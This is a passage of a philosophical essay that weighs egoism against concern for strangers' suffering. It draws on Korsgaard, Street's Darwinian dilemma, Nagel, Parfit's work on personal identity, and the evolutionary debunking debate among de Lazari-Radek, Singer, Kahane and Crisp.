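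In step 4, Kant observes that we treat things as important because they are important to us, and concludes that we must take ourselves to be important. This does not obviously follow. A central bank gives its banknotes their value, but the bank is not itself money. A self-hating collector might agree that his stamps would be worthless if he did not love them, and still think that he is worthless himself. Korsgaard would answer that he trusts his own judgement enough to act on it and so grants himself a kind of authority. Perhaps he does, but deferring to his own judgement about stamps falls far short of thinking that he matters.

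Suppose Korsgaard is right that you must value your own humanity. She recognizes that consistency does not then require you to value anyone else's. It requires you only to admit that your humanity is a source of reasons *for you* and that a stranger's is a source of reasons *for him*. She raises this objection against Gewirth and against Nagel's 1970 view.

Her own answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If you invent a sign, "S", for a sensation that you could never explain to anybody else, and write it down whenever you feel like it, you can never use it wrongly, because whatever seems right to you is right. The sign therefore means nothing. On Korsgaard's reading, a meaning requires one party to lay down a rule and another who might break it. She thinks reasons have the same structure, since a person can also fail to act on a reason. When you deliberate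 alone, the two parties are your thinking self and your acting self. But whatever lets you bind yourself must also let you bind someone else, so reasons, like meanings, are public.

She finds signs of this throughout ordinary life. If I call out your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. If a student comes to your office while you are finishing a letter, and the two of you agree to meet at three o'clock tomorrow, you have made one decision together, rather than each consulting your private reasons and arriving at the same answer by coincidence.

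Korsgaard's comparison with language does not establish enough for her argument. Wittgenstein's argument, if it is sound, rules out reasons that nobody else could *understand*, while she has to rule out reasons that others understand but do not share. Two people bidding for the same vase may each understand perfectly why the other wants it, and may even have discussed it beforehand, without either having any reason to let the other win. The example of the student shows that people can reason together, and Korsgaard asks why this should not be what usually happens. Perhaps it is, but an indifferent agent can still avoid her conclusion if he is able to refuse to reason with others in this way.

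Korsgaard expected the egoist to object that her argument merely describes how easily people give in to pressure. She replied by returning to the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She argued that anyone who hears this as words rather than noise has already recognised the speaker as someone. That is true, but the indifferent agent already knows that the other person is someone and denies that this gives her a reason.

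Korsgaard's argument does have an advantage over Kant's, because she extends it to other animals, which have no maxims. She thinks a pain is painful because of our urge to fight it, and that this is why lying down can help even though the sensation stays the same. She takes pain to be the perception of a reason to change one's condition. She argues that we learn from an animal's cry that it has such a reason, and that we can't hear the cry as mere noise any more than we can a person's words. But a poacher who follows a rabbit's cry to his snare understands the cry and takes it only as a sign that he has caught something to eat.

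### An agent who makes no mistake

Sharon Street shares Korsgaard's view that values come from agents, but she doubts that acting commits us to anything as definite as concern for others. She calls her theory Humean constructivism. On this theory, as Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, something is a reason for you if your judgement that it is one holds up against your other judgements about reasons, and there is no further standard outside your own point of view. Street rejects such standards partly because of an argument from evolution.

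She illustrates this with two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. When each comes across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone, even if it does not know about the poison, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither is mistaken in what it values, because it has no other value that could count against the one it has.

On this theory an agent can still go wrong by getting the facts wrong, as when the first organism eats the plant, or by holding a value that conflicts with her other values. Street adds a few rules that she considers part of valuing anything. If you claim that you must be home by midnight, know that only the last train will get you there, and see no reason to catch it, you are not really judging that you must be home. But none of these rules concerns other people. If the indifferent agent knows the facts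 and her values fit together, the man's pain gives her no reason to stop, and she makes no mistake in walking past.

Many people find this hard to accept, especially when the agent is worse than indifferent. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) notes that most of us want to say that someone who values torturing innocent people for fun is wrong, whatever he thinks. Hopster tries to account for this by counting a moral judgement as objective if it holds from every standpoint. That would be objective enough for most purposes, but a single coherent torturer would be a counterexample. Hopster also cites experiments suggesting that ordinary opinion is less uniform than philosophers assume. In one, by Wright and colleagues, 60 to 85 per cent of answers about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday implied that one side of a disagreement must be mistaken, but only 15 per cent of answers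 about early abortion did.

Greif thinks that Street's theory needs more assumptions than she admits. Suppose our passenger is not perfectly indifferent. She badly wants to get home, but she also has a faint conviction that she ought to help people in pain. Whichever she reasons from first, the other has to give way. Street answers that we should start from the values a person holds most strongly, because they are more truly hers. Greif gives the example of a smoker who cares more about his health than about smoking but reasons from the pleasure of smoking instead. He may be reasoning badly, but he is still valuing something. So the rule that stronger values come first is a substantive claim about how people ought to reason, not part of what valuing is, and Street had promised to do without such claims.

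This objection is a good one, and it affects the case of the indifferent agent. If Street has to assume one norm that does not come from the agent's own standpoint, a defender of concern for others can ask why another is not allowed. But saying that people should follow their strongest values assumes much less than saying which values they should have. Greif also argues that the theory amounts to individual relativism, since what is true for one person may be false for the next, and that it leaves us unable to assess our own distant past and future selves.

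### A problem that everyone shares

In 2016 Street tried to show that even on her own theory everyone might have a reason to take up an ethical outlook. According to Shemmer, she first describes what it takes to value anything, then looks for a serious problem that everyone who values things must face, and finally argues that an ethical outlook is the best solution. Anyone with the problem would then have a reason to adopt that outlook, whatever else they cared about.

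The problem is that we can lose whatever we value. Street's example is Kisa Gotami, a mother in Buddhist tradition who has lost her young son and longs above all for him to be alive again. She cannot bring him back, and she does not want to stop loving him or to withdraw from life. Street suggests that she practice mindfulness meditation, paying attention to everything that passes through her awareness, including her grief. She would come to see that she is distinct from her attachments, and to identify with a point of view that belongs to nobody in particular and from which there is nothing to lose. Street thinks that anyone who reaches this point of view is already looking at the world ethically.

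A student newspaper's account of a later talk, The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"*, explains the connection more fully. Serena sees Victoria, a hiker with a broken leg, and walks away. Street compares Serena to a shopper in a story by the philosopher John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find out whose bag is leaking and then realises that it is his own. He was mistaken about which person in the scene he was, and Street suggests that Serena makes a similar mistake. If Serena is most fundamentally awareness, then she is present in Victoria just as much as in herself. On this view, her mistake is to see a difference between them where there is none, rather than to miss some special property of Victoria's pain.

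Shemmer's objection does not depend on whether the line between one person and another is that thin. He objects that Street uses "loss" in two senses. In the wide sense, it covers any gap between how things are and how we would like them to be. Everyone faces that problem, but it has no single best solution. A man whom his government is persecuting needs to emigrate, while rising seas call for international cooperation. In the narrow sense, it covers only losses that nobody can repair, like Kisa Gotami's. Meditation may be the best response to such losses, but they are not everyone's biggest problem, since the indifferent agent may love nobody very much and her biggest problem tonight may be the train.

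Shemmer also doubts that meditation solves Kisa Gotami's problem. If the point of view that belongs to nobody was hers all along, then from there it is neither better nor worse that her son lived, and her loss was never a problem. If someone had unjustly caused the boy's death, she would have to conclude that the injustice had not harmed her, at least not personally, which Shemmer finds unacceptable.

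Street might say that the new point of view removes only the thought that some suffering is *mine*, and leaves all suffering as bad as before. Someone who adopted it would then have as much reason to relieve the stranger's kidney stone as her own. But Kisa Gotami's grief would be just as bad as before, and she would have every other bereaved mother's to care about as well. If the new point of view instead makes her grief no longer bad, it presumably does the same for the pain of the kidney stone, and so removes the reason to call an ambulance.

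## Whether suffering is simply bad, and what evolution shows about that belief

The indifferent agent may be consistent and still be wrong about the man on the station floor. A *moral realist* thinks that some evaluative claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so she can say that the man's agony is bad and that the indifferent agent has failed to see it. Most people would say something similar if you asked why they had called the ambulance. They would mention his pain, and they might find it odd if you asked what it had to do with them. The realist still has to explain why pain gives a reason to people who don't feel it, and how anyone could know that it does.

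### Nagel in the burns ward

After Nagel gave up his 1970 proof, he relied mainly on what pain is like. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines lying in a hospital burns ward after being rescued from a fire. He wants something for the pain, and the man in the next bed says he hopes they will both get morphine. If Nagel believed that pain gives only the person who feels it a reason to relieve it, he would understand why the man wanted morphine for himself, but he would be baffled that the man wanted Nagel to have some too, and might wonder whether his own groaning was bothering the man.

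Nobody would really be baffled, and Nagel thinks this is because of what we know about pain from having it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When I am in severe pain, I have a reason to want it to stop.
2. What gives me this reason is how the pain feels.
3. How it feels does not depend on who I am. It would be just as dreadful if I forgot my own name.
4. So the fact that the pain is mine is no part of the reason.
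5. So everyone has a reason to want it to stop.

Nagel concludes that suffering is "a bad thing, period", not just bad for the sufferer. Stuart Rachels rejects Nagel's other arguments against egoism but thinks this one has some force.

Someone who holds the instrumental theory would reject premise 2, because she thinks pain gives you a reason only if you want it to stop. Parfit replied by imagining a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and that he will hate it when it comes. If his reasons depended on what he wants now, he would have no reason to choose the ache. Parfit thought it obvious that he does have a reason, and that it comes from what the agony would be like.

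In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit held that all suffering is bad both for the sufferer and impersonally, and that our reasons to want it not to happen do not depend on our desires. He imagined a man who doesn't care about agony he will feel on future Tuesdays. If this man can have a reason to avoid that agony without caring about it, then someone indifferent to a stranger's suffering can't escape the stranger's claim on her just by saying that she doesn't care. But the man is ignoring his own future pain, so an egoist can agree that he is irrational and still deny that a stranger's pain gives anyone else a reason to care.

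### Bad, or only bad for him

The egoist can also accept Nagel's first two premises. The size of a gas bill depends on how much gas someone burned, not on whose bill it is, yet only the householder has to pay it. Likewise, the strength of the reason to relieve a pain may depend entirely on how the pain feels, while only the person who feels it has that reason. So besides the claim that the feeling makes pain bad, Nagel needs the claim that nothing else determines who has a reason to act.

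Forgetting your name doesn't establish this. If you woke from an anaesthetic with a terrible pain in your side and no memory of your name or history, you would still know which pain to complain about, because you would feel it. The egoist thinks her pain matters to her because she is the one feeling it, not because it belongs to someone with her name, and she would still be the one feeling it if she had amnesia.

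A realist can answer that people in pain notice that it is awful, and do not usually seem to notice a badness that exists only for them. This is a fair description, but you can examine a pain from the inside only if it is yours, so introspection can't show whether its awfulness gives reasons to anyone else. It therefore supports step 1, that my suffering gives me a reason to relieve it, much better than step 3, that yours gives me one too.

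The burns ward case supports step 3 in a different way, because the pain in it is not yours. Most of us find it reasonable for the neighbour to hope you get morphine, and would think less of him if he didn't care. The egoist can explain his hope as kindness or good manners, but she has to deny that your pain gives him any reason for it. If her denial strikes you as plainly wrong, you have some ground for rejecting egoism. You are then trusting an intuition, and it's reasonable to ask where it came from.

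### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good answer. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to avoid what threatens their lives, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. Creatures who thought they should repay kindness with harm, or attack their own children, would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to experience being groomed as calling for some help in return, which suggests that such tendencies are older than human reasoning.

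Street suggests that we inherit crude tendencies, such as feeling drawn to feed our young, rather than philosophical beliefs about reasons, and that these tendencies influence what we believe when we reflect. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that other males have fathered, our considered moral views would probably be different. She admits that this is partly speculation, and her argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

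The realist must say how these evolutionary influences relate to the evaluative truths she believes in. If she denies any relation, Street argues, it would be luck if selection had given us true evaluative beliefs, just as it would be luck to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist may object that we have been steering, since people have reflected on their values for thousands of years. Street answers that we can test a value only against our other values, so if selection has distorted all of them, the values we use to correct the others are distorted too.

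Alternatively, the realist may say that selection favoured people who could recognise evaluative truths, just as it favoured people who could spot predators. Street treats this *tracking account* as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the *adaptive link account*. On the rival hypothesis, the belief that you should care for your children helped your ancestors, whether or not it was true, because it got them to care for their children, much as a reflex helps by pulling your hand off a hot surface.

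She thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better. It does not need independent evaluative truths. It is also easier to understand, because we know how failing to notice a fire could kill someone, but not how failing to notice a value could. It also explains beliefs that many of us now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of our own group. A tracking theorist can hardly say that people came to believe this because it was true.

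A realist might suggest that our ability to recognise value was a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics must have been. Street replies that an ability to detect truths about value that are independent of our attitudes would have to be highly specialised, and could no more have arisen by accident than the human eye could. If the other ability already included some basic grasp of value, the realist still has to explain where that came from. Street concludes that we should give up realism and take evaluative truth to depend on the attitudes we have, whatever caused them.

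### What the dilemma does to pain

Realists often reply that pain, at least, is bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street addresses only the claim that your pain gives *you* a reason to stop it, because if realists can't defend this claim, they have little hope of showing that your pain gives anyone else a reason. Her answer depends on what "pain" means.

"Pain" might mean a kind of sensation that a person could have without minding it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a man with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it's hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If a realist insists that it does, Street can ask why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations.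 Natural selection easily explains this, because an animal that liked the feeling of its bones breaking would have been less likely to survive and reproduce.

Pain might instead be, by definition, a sensation that the creature feeling it is moved to avoid or end. Street thinks this view is more plausible, but it makes whether pain is bad depend on the creature's own attitude to it. She concludes that a realist who accepts it has given up the claim that pain is bad independently of our attitudes.

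Realists can resist that conclusion. Street notes that they can agree that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace. They hold only that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, a realist can say that the pain of the man at the station is bad partly because he can't stand it, but that, given that he can't, it's bad whatever the passengers think. Street could then ask how we know that it is bad for a creature to undergo something it can't stand, and the Darwinian dilemma would apply to that belief too. So the point about the word "pain" adds little to her case.

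It is easy to see why natural selection would have led people to believe that their own pain is bad, but much less clear why it would have led them to believe that a stranger's pain matters as much as their own.

### Using evolution to break Sidgwick's tie

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use that difference to attack the dualism of practical reason, Sidgwick's conclusion that egoism and benevolence are equally well supported and can conflict. They agree with Sidgwick that reason can grasp self-evident moral truths. They also accept that an intuition can lose its authority if something other than its truth explains why we have it, which is the central idea of a *debunking argument*. Combining the two, they argue:

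1. If a process that does not track truth explains why people have an intuition, the intuition gives little support to the corresponding belief.
2. Evolution explains the intuition that we should put our own good first, because people who look after themselves are more likely to survive and leave descendants.
3. Evolution also explains the intuition that we owe more to our families and friends.
4. Evolution does not explain the intuition of universal benevolence, since acting on it would mean making sacrifices for strangers whenever they would gain more than we and our families would lose.
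5. The best explanation of that intuition is that we grasp its truth by reason.
6. So benevolence keeps the support of our intuitions, while egoism and partiality lose it.
7. So the dualism is resolved in favour of benevolence.

Premise 5 answers Street's question about where a capacity to recognise moral truth could have come from. The ability to reason clearly helped our ancestors to survive. It also let them grasp some truths that were of no use to them, and the principle of benevolence may be one of those. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Point of View of the Universe*, the 2014 book in which Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer developed the argument, they also think that judging an act to be right brings a corresponding desire with it, and so can move people to act.

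Suppose you are again at the station with one dose of the painkiller, which would spare you three hours of pain or the stranger five. You may feel strongly that you ought to keep the dose. On this argument, you should give that feeling little weight, because you would have it whether or not it was right. You can trust the less forceful thought that his five hours are worse than your three, because natural selection did not favor it.

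Premise 5 is the least secure, since ruling out evolution doesn't rule out other causes unrelated to truth. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, suggests that the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent God may have spread the belief in benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that an intuition may have other distorting causes. According to Hooker, they claim only that when two widely shared intuitions conflict, we should prefer the one that lacks such an explanation.

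They also look for agreement among traditions, citing thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism who taught something like benevolence. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who has argued with them about this for more than a decade, points out that most of these teachings concern roles and reciprocal duties, which are far from an impersonal principle about everyone's good. An egoist could equally point out that the same traditions generally allow or require some self-love.

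### Two brothers or eight cousins

Crisp (2016) argues in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that evolution does not distinguish between egoism and benevolence, because we would not expect it to produce either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. A full brother shares on average half of one's genes and a first cousin an eighth. Those rescues would therefore save as many copies of Haldane's genes, on average, as his death destroyed, but an egoist would not be interested in that calculation.

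Hooker gives the example of Jack, who is too old to father more children and can help only one person: his elderly mother, his daughter of thirty-three, or himself. According to egoism, he should help himself, since that would benefit him most. According to ordinary morality, he should help his mother if she would gain much more than the others. Selection would favour helping the daughter, who may still have children. So neither egoism nor ordinary morality fits the evolutionary explanation very well.

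Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that selection would not favour pure egoism, but argue that it would favour something closer to egoism than to benevolence. Looking after yourself usually improves your chances of leaving descendants, while making sacrifices for strangers usually reduces them. Most parents' happiness depends so much on their children's that even an egoist would make sacrifices for them. For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about two hundred, and we would not expect selection to produce concern for outsiders who could not be expected to cooperate.

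This reply shows that egoism is closer than benevolence to what evolution would favour, but it leaves open whether evolution explains the egoist's actual belief. She doesn't just think that her own good matters, which a utilitarian also believes. She thinks that nobody else's good gives her any reason at all. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that such a person would probably have done badly in a small community, so evolution may better explain why most of us reject egoism. It is useful to separate the beliefs:

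| Belief | Would we expect natural selection to favour it? |
|---|---|
| My own pain is bad | yes, very strongly |
| I should put myself and my family first | yes |
| Only my own good gives me reasons | probably not |
| Everyone's good counts equally | no |

The debunking argument is therefore stronger against ordinary partiality than against the egoism that troubled Sidgwick. It gives you some reason to distrust the feeling that you may keep the painkiller because the pain is yours, but much less reason to distrust egoism as a theory, though that theory has other problems.

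### Whether benevolence escapes

Peter Andes argued in 2019 that benevolence is open to debunking as well. Crisp suggests one way to debunk it. Selection gave us some concern for the people around us, and universal benevolence extends that concern to everyone, just as egoism extends our concern for ourselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that selection would not have produced any concern for distant strangers. But if people first cared about their children and neighbours, and later reasoned that strangers were no different, their reasoning still began from a concern that evolution explains. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues more generally that moral reflection is not independent of evolutionary influence.

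This worry need not be fatal, because we often reach truths from unreliable beginnings. An astronomer's calculations can be correct even if astrology first interested her in the planets. But she can check her results against the sky, whereas a defender of benevolence can check her principle only against other things that seem true to her. This is why Street thinks that reflection can't correct the original distortion.

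Andes's more important objection is that debunking arguments are irrelevant if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about reason. They agree with Sidgwick that a belief may be rational even if it has a causal explanation. An egoist who finds her principle self-evident can therefore defend it in the same way, and Andes concludes that evolution debunks both her principle and theirs, or neither. Crisp makes a similar point with arithmetic. Selection presumably favoured people who could add, but nobody doubts for that reason that 7 + 5 = 12.

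Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that a faulty grasp of arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors to survive, so selection had to favour getting sums right, whereas it did not have to favour getting morality right. This is a good explanation of why evolution does not cast doubt on arithmetic, but it distinguishes arithmetic from benevolence as well as from the egoist's intuition. Our ancestors' need to count well is some evidence that people can count, but rather weak evidence that they can see what matters from the point of view of the universe. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

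### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality and does not explain benevolence, but argues that this doesn't help. Benevolence requires you to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Before you can decide who should get a painkiller, you need to know that pain is bad for people, and few beliefs have a better evolutionary explanation than that one.

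If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. You would know that the stranger's good was as important as yours, but you would have no reason to think that curing his kidney stone would do him any good. Sidgwick feared that his dualism would turn the ordered world of duty, which he called a "Cosmos", into chaos. Kahane says that order would return, but only because the Cosmos would be "utterly empty". A few ideas of the good life might survive because they are hard to explain as aids to reproduction, such as one devoted to celibate communion with God, but a utilitarian who promoted only those goods would not call an ambulance for the stranger.

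De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this objection in 2012. They said that if evolution debunks every theory of welfare, no theory has an advantage over the others, but this does not show that all of them are false. Kahane agrees, but says it would leave us with no reason to believe any of them. He compares us to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then learn that someone brainwashed them all into admiring him. They should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

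There are several ways to rescue the belief about pain, but Kahane argues that each also rescues partiality:

- *Reason confirms that pain is bad.* Many people will say that reason confirms that parents owe more to their own children.
- *We may assume that pain is bad and explain why selection led us to a true belief.* Knut Skarsaune has defended realism in roughly this way. If pain really is bad, then selection gave us a true belief about it, although it favoured the belief only because pain goes with injury. But if we may assume what we are sure of, so may the defender of partiality.
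- *Evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, so their evolutionary origin doesn't discredit them.* In that case it doesn't discredit partial attitudes either, and we have far more of those than impartial ones.

A better reply is that evolution gave us the capacity to feel pain, and we may learn that pain is bad from feeling it. A child who touches a hot stove doesn't need an inherited belief that burns are bad. If we do learn it this way, the badness of pain helps to explain our belief that it is bad, so the belief is unlike one produced by brainwashing. Partiality seems to have no such defence, because nothing you feel when you look at your daughter shows you that a stranger's daughter matters less.

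Kahane considers a version of this reply and objects that we may be confusing the feeling of pain, to which we have direct access, with the further fact that it is bad. It's unclear how we could perceive that fact, especially if it is a necessary truth that we know by reason. Selection would also have disposed us to believe that our pain was bad whenever we felt it, so we can't be confident that we are simply noticing its badness. This is a strong objection to a realist who thinks that badness is something beyond how pain feels. It has less force against someone who thinks that when you know what agony is like, there is nothing further to find out about whether it is bad for you.

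The reply would therefore protect the belief that pain is bad for the person who feels it. Introspection in the burns ward supported only this belief, which the egoist already accepts. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that experience teaches us that agony is bad for whoever has it, and that reason teaches us that one person's good is as important as another's. This position is coherent, although Kahane suspects that the two sources of knowledge fit together badly. But the case for caring about a stranger's suffering would still depend on reason, and so on the disputed claim that benevolence is self-evident.

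### Crisp changes his mind

In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (December 2025), a short reply to an earlier paper of the same title, he doubts that self-interest has the rational standing he gave it. He still thinks that evolutionary arguments threaten egoism no more than benevolence, since selection would favour neither. But the two principles now look different to him when he compares them directly.

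Crisp treats each principle as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. The utilitarian principle is only that if one act would create more total happiness than another, this counts in its favour, other things being equal. Crisp answers the objection that this might require an injustice by imagining two acts that involve exactly the same injustice, one of which would also produce more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to prefer that act.

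He then imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He is much less sure in this case that reason favours the outcome in which he does better, and more inclined to look for a debunking explanation of the feeling that it does. He thinks this is because the first choice is about *value* and the second about *identity*. He asks of the first, "how could it be rational just to waste value, for no reason?" In the second, the mere fact that he is one of the two people seems to him a less secure basis for a rational judgement.

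Crisp imagines visiting two distant planets. On one, rational beings are willing to sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, the beings are entirely unselfish and will give up their own good for others, putting no weight on the fact that it is theirs. Crisp doubts the rationality of the first group more.

Most people would probably agree that the unselfish beings are not confused, even if they seem strange or saintly. If that is right, it counts directly against Sidgwick's conviction that it is irrational to sacrifice your own happiness to any other end, because these beings do so all the time. It doesn't show that favouring yourself is irrational. To show that, we would need to imagine a third planet, where people give their own good some extra weight, and find those people irrational. But that planet would be much like Earth, and most of us think Earth's inhabitants are reasonable enough.

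Crisp may also be too confident about the principle of value. He supposes that anyone who rejects it has overlooked the words "other things being equal", but Taurek's objection does not depend on overlooking them. Taurek denied that separate people's losses add up, so he would not agree that a rescuer who saves one stranger instead of five wastes anything. He could accept that there is a reason to produce the greater happiness in Crisp's example if it all belongs to one person. But Crisp's principle is about happiness summed over everybody, which takes step 5 for granted.

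Two of Crisp's other changes of mind make egoism look less secure to him. He now takes more seriously the Buddhist view that there is no lasting self, and egoism is hard to state without one. He has also come to think that the idea of free will is incoherent, which makes him more willing to describe the world in terms of good and bad events instead of reasons for action. Instead of telling you that you have a reason to free a prisoner, he might say it would be better if the prisoner were no longer suffering in prison. The claim that a stranger's agony is bad fits easily into such a description. But the question of why it should give *you* a reason would then no longer arise, so it would go unanswered.

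Benevolence now seems more secure to Crisp than egoism, but he says that he should not conclude that it is true. Philosophers as well informed and careful as he is disagree with him, and he has no good reason to think that he judges better than they do. He argues that the rational response is to suspend judgement, which he calls *Pyrrhonian scepticism* after the ancient school that recommended it. He thinks that you can't stop a position from *appearing* true to you, but you can give up the belief that the appearance is accurate. He concludes that he and his opponents, de Lazari-Radek and Singer, should spend less time trying to convert each other and more time trying to understand each other's views.

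Crisp thinks that Sidgwick gave too little credit to deontology, and that it deserves to be taken as seriously as egoism and utilitarianism. He doubts that philosophers are any closer to agreement about these theories than they were a century ago. He suggests that they set the debate aside for now and study the evolutionary origins of morality, how we could have moral knowledge, and why people disagree about ethics.

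Crisp allows the moralist less confidence than Hills did, but his policy still leaves room for some confident moral judgements, because peers agree on some moral questions. Utilitarians and deontologists dispute whether you must give up the painkiller, but nearly all of them think that the stranger's agony gives you *some* reason to help him. If you followed Crisp's advice, you might suspend judgement about the painkiller and still be confident that you should call the ambulance. You would have to be much less confident about whether the stranger's agony would be bad independently of everyone's attitudes, since Street and Parfit thought carefully about that question and reached opposite conclusions.

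## Whether the boundary between persons is deep enough to matter

The egoist's reply to Nadia, that the woman of seventy would still be her, assumes that being the same person is reason enough for concern. Sidgwick was not sure it is. He asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume thought, one part of the series should care more about another part than about "any other series". Parfit quotes this question in *Reasons and Persons* and defends an account of persons that makes it hard to answer. If there is less to being the same person than we suppose, you may have less reason to favour yourself, and the difference between you and the stranger at the station may matter less too.

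### One brain, two bodies

Parfit thinks most of us believe that whether some future person will be *me* is a deep fact, separate from any facts about bodies and minds, and that the answer must be yes or no. He rejects this belief. On his own view, *Reductionism*, a person's continued existence just consists in the continuity of a brain and body and in the links between mental events, as when someone remembers a holiday or carries out a plan. He compares people with political parties, such as the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. We can ask whether the old party ended or lived on as one of the two new ones, but if we knew everything its members had done, there would be no further fact to learn.

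Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, took up a case that David Wiggins had imagined, in which one person divides like an amoeba. In the version he gave in 1984, the person is one of three identical triplets, and his body and his brothers' brains have suffered fatal injuries. Put yourself in his place:

1. If surgeons moved your whole brain into one brother's body, you would wake up in that body with your own memories and character.
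2. Some people have survived strokes or injuries that destroyed half of the brain. So you would also survive if the surgeons moved only half of yours and destroyed the rest, provided that either half could do the work of both.
3. Now the surgeons move one half into each brother, and both operations succeed. Two people wake up who have your character and seem to remember your life.
4. You cannot be both of them, because they are two people. They could live on different continents, or play each other at tennis.
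5. You cannot be just one of them, because nothing favours either over the other.
6. So neither of them is you.
7. Yet your relation to each is the one you would have had to the only survivor in step 2, and there it gave you everything you want from survival.
8. So the operation is about as good as ordinary survival, and identity is not what matters.

Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Someone who feared the operation as he would fear death would be like someone who heard that a drug would double his remaining years and thought taking it would kill him.

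The operation will probably stay impossible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging it. But to treat epilepsy, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of some patients' brains, and this appears to produce the operation's strangest feature, two streams of consciousness that are each unaware of the other. David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity by saying that two people had shared your body all along and only separated at the operation. Parfit replied that, before the operation, each of them would have the same psychological links to the other's later life as to his own, although they are different people.

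Parfit concludes that what matters is *Relation R*, which consists of two kinds of psychological link. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman can be continuous with the child she once was even if she has forgotten most of her childhood.

### How much self-concern is left

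Suppose that Parfit is right about what persons are. He distinguishes two views about how you should then regard your own future:

- On the *Moderate Claim*, Relation R gives you a reason to be specially concerned about it.
- On the *Extreme Claim*, only the deep further fact could have given you such a reason. Since there is no such fact, you have none.

John Perry, a Reductionist, accepts something like the Extreme Claim. He thinks that if you know somebody will be in pain tomorrow, you have some reason to prevent it, and learning that this person is you does not in itself add to that reason. If Perry is right, you have more reason to use the single dose of painkiller to prevent the stranger's five hours of pain than your own three.

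Parfit tried to refute the Extreme Claim, which says that we have no reason for special concern about our own futures if personal identity involves no deep further fact. He compared that fact to the sun and the psychological links within a life to the moon, which may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun has set. He later admitted that this was no answer, since an opponent can reply that night is still not day. He also pointed out that we rightly have special concern for our children, though no deep fact of identity connects us to them. But an extremist can ask why we should care now about what happens to them later, just as he asks it about ourselves. Parfit concluded that people can reasonably hold either the Extreme Claim or its denial, and that he knew of no argument that refuted either.

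Parfit wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he became a Reductionist. "I now live in the open air", he wrote, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. But he distinguished this effect from a justification for caring differently. He also expected the effect to be limited, because special concern for our own futures is a product of evolution and soon returns after we argue ourselves out of it.

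Parfit thought he could show something more modest. Nadia at thirty has fewer direct connections with herself at seventy than with herself next week. If connectedness is part of what matters, she is not irrational to care somewhat less about her old age. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, doubts that connectedness has this role. If you heard that someone would torture you after Alzheimer's disease had taken most of your memories and plans, you would dread it as much as torture before the disease, although few connections would remain. Steuwer infers that continuity is enough to justify self-concern. He also thinks continuity is all-or-nothing, so on his view whole lives remain the units that matter. The example is good but not decisive, because the dread might come from the belief in a deep self that Parfit asks us to give up.

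Parfit also applied his view to step 5, whether reasons to relieve suffering add up across people. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons, since a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a burden. Parfit agreed about compensation, but held that the benefit might still *outweigh* the burden. He argued that if the unity of each life is less deep, so is the division between lives. If we could help only one of two nations, we would not choose the one where we could relieve less suffering just because its earlier centuries had been less happy. If persons are like nations, perhaps we should treat lives in the same way and relieve as much suffering as we can.

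This gives the utilitarian some support, as Parfit claimed, but Reductionism can also count against utilitarianism. If a child's relation to the adult she will become is somewhat like a relation to another person, we may doubt whether it is fair to burden the child when only the adult will benefit. Someone who, like Taurek, refuses to add up separate people's losses could then refuse to add up losses within one life as well.

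### Suffering without an owner

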